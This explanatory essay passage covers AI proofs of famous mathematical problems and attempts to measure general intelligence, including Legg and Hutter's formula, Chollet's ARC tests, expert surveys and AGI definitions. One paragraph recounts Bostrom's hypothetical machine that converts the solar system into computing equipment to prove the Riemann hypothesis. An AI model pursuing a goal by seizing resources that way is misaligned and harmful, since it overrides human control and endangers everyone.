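| Riemann | A Millennium problem, and the most famous of all | Very high | Found much of the proof, with months of expert guidance |

The Navier–Stokes and Riemann results clearly meet the criteria. The Riemann proof had the most human help, but the prize required only that the computer play a major role. The unit distance result is a reasonable candidate. The Jacobian counterexample is harder to judge, since the rules required a sophisticated proof and its great merit is that it is so easy to check. That seems more like a flaw in the rules than in the counterexample, because people had tried and failed to find one for decades.

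Simon and Newell predicted in 1957 that a computer would "discover and prove" an important theorem. Computers have now proved several, though a person posed the question in each of these four cases.

### What the results suggest about other problems

In August 2026, between the Jacobian and Navier–Stokes results, Gowers published a post titled *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* The four results offer some evidence on his question. Three of them depend on finding an unusual object: a set of points, a polynomial rule and a flow that breaks down. A system that can try hundreds of ideas has an advantage in such a search. The Riemann hypothesis is different because it concerns every zero of a function, so no single example could prove it. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, noted that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people, if any,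 know all of that well, whereas a language model has been trained on much of it.

These successes give little indication of how often the systems fail. OpenAI's agents tried every open Millennium problem in September, and the company announced a solution to one. On a small budget, GPT-6 Astra solved only two of the 68 open problems in FrontierMath Erdős.

Gowers's group in Cambridge had been trying to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it. Language models now prove such theorems without those insights, which has removed one of the group's main motives. He calls this the "bitter lesson", AI researchers' name for the finding that general methods with a great deal of computing power repeatedly outperform methods based on human understanding. McCarthy had found much the same with chess. Buckmaster also drew a comparison with chess, calling the Navier–Stokes announcement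 "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment".

Others drew conclusions about tasks far from mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had won his bet on the olympiad, described the Riemann hypothesis as the one mathematical result people had named in advance as a warning sign of "dangerously advanced AI". He may have had in mind *Superintelligence* (2014), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine that is asked to prove the hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing equipment to do it. But Bostrom used the hypothesis to illustrate how a very powerful machine might pursue a harmless-looking goal disastrously. His story gives no reason to think that only such a machine could find a proof.

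Williams takes Yudkowsky's reading seriously but also considers the opposite one, that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and programming. A model might then prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding. Success in mathematics can be checked unusually reliably, and Lean can reject bad proofs as often as necessary, whereas a wedding planner gets only one attempt and guests may disagree about whether it succeeded.

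## Attempts to measure the range of tasks directly, 2007 to 2026

People who drew broad conclusions from a chess match or a proof had to infer a system's ability at many tasks from its performance on one. Since 2007, some researchers have instead tried to measure a system's range directly, either by testing it on many tasks or by testing how well it learns new ones.

### Legg and Hutter's sum over environments

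Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter condensed some 70 existing definitions of intelligence into one sentence: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ ∈ E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which may be a program, an animal or a person.
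- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, Υ(π).

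The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on it. A test-taker asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although Legg and Hutter give a formula that fits the same numbers and continues with 58.

Suppose there are only two environments, a coin game and chess. In the coin game, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. An agent that guesses at random is right a third of the time, and one that always guesses one head is right half the time. The description lengths below are invented.

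| | Length | Weight | Chess machine | Simple learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two coins | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.043 | 0.063 |

The learner gets the higher score, although it loses every game of chess. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter concluded that Deep Blue's universal intelligence was very low. They added that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had adapted it.

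The formula can't serve as a test, because no program can work out K for every environment. It may also overcorrect, because a real description of chess needs far more than ten bits, and even at 100 bits its weight would be below 10<sup>−30</sup>. Perfect chess would then add practically nothing to the total, and neither would diagnosing patients or proving theorems. The lengths also depend on the programming language used for the descriptions. Legg and Hutter answered that changing the language alters any length by no more than a fixed amount, but a change of 20 bits multiplies or divides a weight by about a million. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike concluded that this dependence makes the measure subjective. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights.

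Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, proposed a version that a laboratory could run:

1. A computer generates games at random in a language for describing games. Games with short descriptions that run quickly come up more often.
2. The agent gets a fixed amount of time for each game. It can practise without penalty until it chooses to start the part that counts.
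3. Its result is its average score per round. A total would reward an agent that played badly but very fast.
4. The final measure is the plain average over all the games. It needs no weights, because simple games are already more common in the sample.

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) took a similar approach, using random programs instead of games. DeepMind's later Atari tests used many games, but not randomly generated ones.

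### Chollet's objection to measuring skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that even a long list of tasks measures the wrong thing, because developers can "buy" skill at any task they know about in advance. They can build in knowledge, as Deep Blue's designers did, or supply more practice, as with OpenAI Five, which needed 45,000 years' worth of Dota games. Chollet imagined a program that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and in a new situation looks up the nearest one. With enough stored examples, it could master any game but would have learned nothing it could use elsewhere.

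This also explains why the old inference seemed natural. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that are useful for many other things. A program's skill may instead be evidence of its programmers' intelligence or the size of its training set.

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In outline, and leaving out several terms, his measure averages this ratio over a range of tasks:

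(skill reached × how far the task differs from what the system has met) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

By Chollet's definition, if two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at an equally unfamiliar game, the one that needed fewer practice games is more intelligent. In his view, a score has meaning only for a stated range of tasks, because no system, including a human being, is intelligent in an absolute sense. People are good at finding short routes on a flat map, for example, but almost helpless in four dimensions.

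### Three versions of ARC

Chollet's paper came with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A simple rule might be to fill every closed outline with red. Solving the puzzles takes only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and inside versus outside. Every puzzle is different, and the ones used for scoring are secret.

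| Version | Early result | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20% in the 2020 competition | Nearly saturated |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 24% in the 2025 competition | 91% in the 2026 competition |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Below 1% for the best language models | 81% or 100%, depending on the set-up |

ARC-AGI-1 lasted longest. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the newest version, credits the breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1 to models that reason at length before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3. In its most expensive setting, o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle. In the Science News article *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the computer scientist Ben Recht said, "There's nothing about ARC that's general." José Hernández-Orallo suggested in the article that the test might mainly measure how well a model recognises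 images, since older models had done well on similar puzzles described in words.

ARC's own designers now suspect that developers have used heavy training to improve performance on the first two versions. A model can generate millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful ones. While solving an ARC puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, the codes used in ARC's files, although its instructions neither mentioned ARC nor gave the codes. This is good evidence that the model had trained on a lot of ARC material, though it does not show how much that helped. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that solves a puzzle can reuse the rule it found in closely related tasks.

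ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles of earlier versions with small games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid, tries actions, and has to work out how the game works and how to win. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed when they first played the game, so a model that tries everything scores poorly.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. The score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, and had completed a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the standard test software, which did not preserve the model's reasoning between moves. Keeping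 the reasoning and condensing long histories tripled the score.

The newer GPT-6 Astra showed the same effect in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model keep only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% without, and that Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard software, at 81.2%.

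The standard software makes it easier to compare companies' models. But the higher scores are better evidence of what the models can do, since human players also remember their thoughts from one move to the next. ARC-AGI-3's designers had said that a system would beat the test by matching people's efficiency on games it had never seen, and Astra did so within six months.

Even so, the score covers only part of what Chollet wanted to measure. It counts moves in the game but not the reasoning behind each move or the enormous amount of text and practice used to train the model. Human players also bring years of experience, though far less of it. The result shows that Astra learns a new game in very few moves, but leaves open whether it learns efficiently in Chollet's full sense.

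ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, is now working on ARC-AGI-4, which is meant to require new ideas. The foundation describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target, so it openly includes the AI effect in its plans.

### Researchers' forecasts for many tasks

Surveys were another way to look beyond a single task. In 2016, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of a long list of tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. The table compares four of the median forecasts with what happened.

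| Task | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 2024 | Language models did this well for widely used languages by about 2023 |
| Writing a high-school essay | 2026 | ChatGPT could do it in late 2022 |
| Driving a truck | 2027 | Driverless trucks began working on a few American routes in 2025 |
| Proving theorems fit for leading journals | About 2060 | AI proved several in 2026 |

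The researchers' forecasts were close for translation, a few years too late for essays and more than thirty years too late for theorems. The survey asked about a system that also chose which theorems to prove, whereas people chose the questions behind the best-known results of 2026, but the error on theorems is large even so. Simon's 1957 forecasts for chess and theorems were too early, so experts have no consistent bias that one could correct for.

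Answers about AI in general are harder to trust. The researchers gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at all tasks within 45 years, but put the automation of all jobs 120 years away. Jobs consist of tasks, so the 75-year gap makes little sense and suggests that the question's wording strongly affected the answers. Respondents to a 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), again put human-level AI at about 2060, although several forecasts for particular tasks had moved closer. In a larger survey that Grace led in 2023, the date moved to 2047.

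### Whether any benchmark can be general

Raji and colleagues argued in 2021 that a "general" benchmark is like the museum in the *Sesame Street* picture book that gave their paper its title. The museum claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. Grover walks through rooms with labels such as "Things You Find On a Wall" until he reaches a last door, marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. A benchmark's makers likewise choose some tasks, usually because data are easy to get, and calling the benchmark "general" hides how arbitrary the choice was. A benchmark can be a valid test of something specific, but adding more tasks never makes it a test of everything.

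Psychologists faced a similar difficulty with people and partly solved it. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a modest set of tests predicts performance on many more. In 2024 the psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found the same pattern in language models. The scores of 591 models on 12 tests were correlated strongly enough to indicate a general factor. If there is such a factor, a benchmark can be informative about tasks it leaves out.

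The tendency of scores on different tests to rise together is good evidence that a benchmark score is informative about more than its own questions. It is weaker evidence of general intelligence. Larger models with more training do better at most things, which is enough to produce the pattern, and Ilić and Gignac left open whether the common factor reflects intelligence or accumulated knowledge. All 12 tests also used written questions. In Chollet's comparison with sport, people who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so one can speak of general fitness, but this does not mean that a fit person could survive on Venus.

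### Two definitions that try to fix the bar

Companies and journalists often use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the point at which AI matches people across the board, usually without saying how anyone would recognise it. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid. One side is performance, meaning how a system compares with people at a task. The other is generality, the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. The levels of performance are:

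- Emerging: about as good as an unskilled person, or slightly better
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- Expert: at least at the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- Virtuoso: at least at the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

Each level has a narrow and a general version. The table reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists Deep Blue and AlphaGo as narrow virtuosos. Morris and colleagues handled uneven abilities by asking what a system can do on most mental tasks. A model that was superhuman at some tasks but no better than an unskilled person at most of them would count only as emerging AGI, the level they gave the chatbots of 2023. The weakness of "most" is that the answer depends on which tasks go on the list. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also objected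 to having only two degrees of generality and proposed five. Google DeepMind's later *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) replaces the single grade with a profile of separate mental abilities.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) defined AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their score gives equal weight to ten abilities taken from a leading theory of human intelligence.

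| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

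Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new should get the same points for speed as one that can. A system with no long-term memory and full marks in everything else would score 90%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes ways of averaging that penalise such gaps. Under the strictest ones, a single zero makes the overall score zero. The geometric mean, for example, multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, which would give GPT-5 0% instead of 57%.

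The choice of average affects how progress is measured but not the threshold for AGI, which is a score of 100% and so requires full marks in every area. The definition also gives no extra credit for exceptional ability. Its mathematics stops at calculus, where GPT-5 already has full marks. Neither proving the Riemann hypothesis nor beating the world chess champion would add a point. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure what educated people can commonly do, so they left out almost everything that earlier generations had treated as a milestone.

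### One model in three fields

Deep Blue only played chess, so in 1997 nobody could compare its performance across different fields. Language models can attempt tasks in games, theorem proving and medical diagnosis, which makes the comparison possible. OpenAI's o3 is a convenient case because different groups tested it in all three fields in 2025.

In August 2025 Google's Kaggle platform held a chess tournament for eight language models, the first event of its Game Arena. The models received the position as text and could not use a chess program. A model that failed four times to produce a legal move lost the game, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 lost all four of its games against o3 this way. In the final, o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none. Former world champion Magnus Carlsen, who was commentating, estimated o3's rating at about 1200, the level of a casual club player. By the Elo formula,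 a player rated 1200 could expect to score about one point in 10,000 games against someone rated 2800.

Even without Microsoft's orchestrator, o3 correctly diagnosed the company's journal cases nearly four times as often as doctors working without references. It also solved about 10% of the FrontierMath problems. We would expect a person with those two results to play chess decently, or at least not to give away their queen. Someone who judged o3 by its chess would have badly underestimated its ability to diagnose those cases.

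This comparison is consistent with a general factor. Among the language models tested, o3 was the best at chess and, in Microsoft's table, better at diagnosis than GPT-4o. Correlated scores help to predict which of two models will do better on another task, but they don't predict how either will compare with people, which is what most milestone claims were about.

These chess results are now old. By early 2026 Google's Gemini 3 models led the Game Arena's chess ranking, but it rates models against one another, so its ratings cannot be compared with human ratings. The more recent ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that the best models have become very good at unfamiliar games, at least simple ones without time pressure. Dedicated chess programs are still the obvious choice for chess, and a language model that is allowed to use tools can run one.
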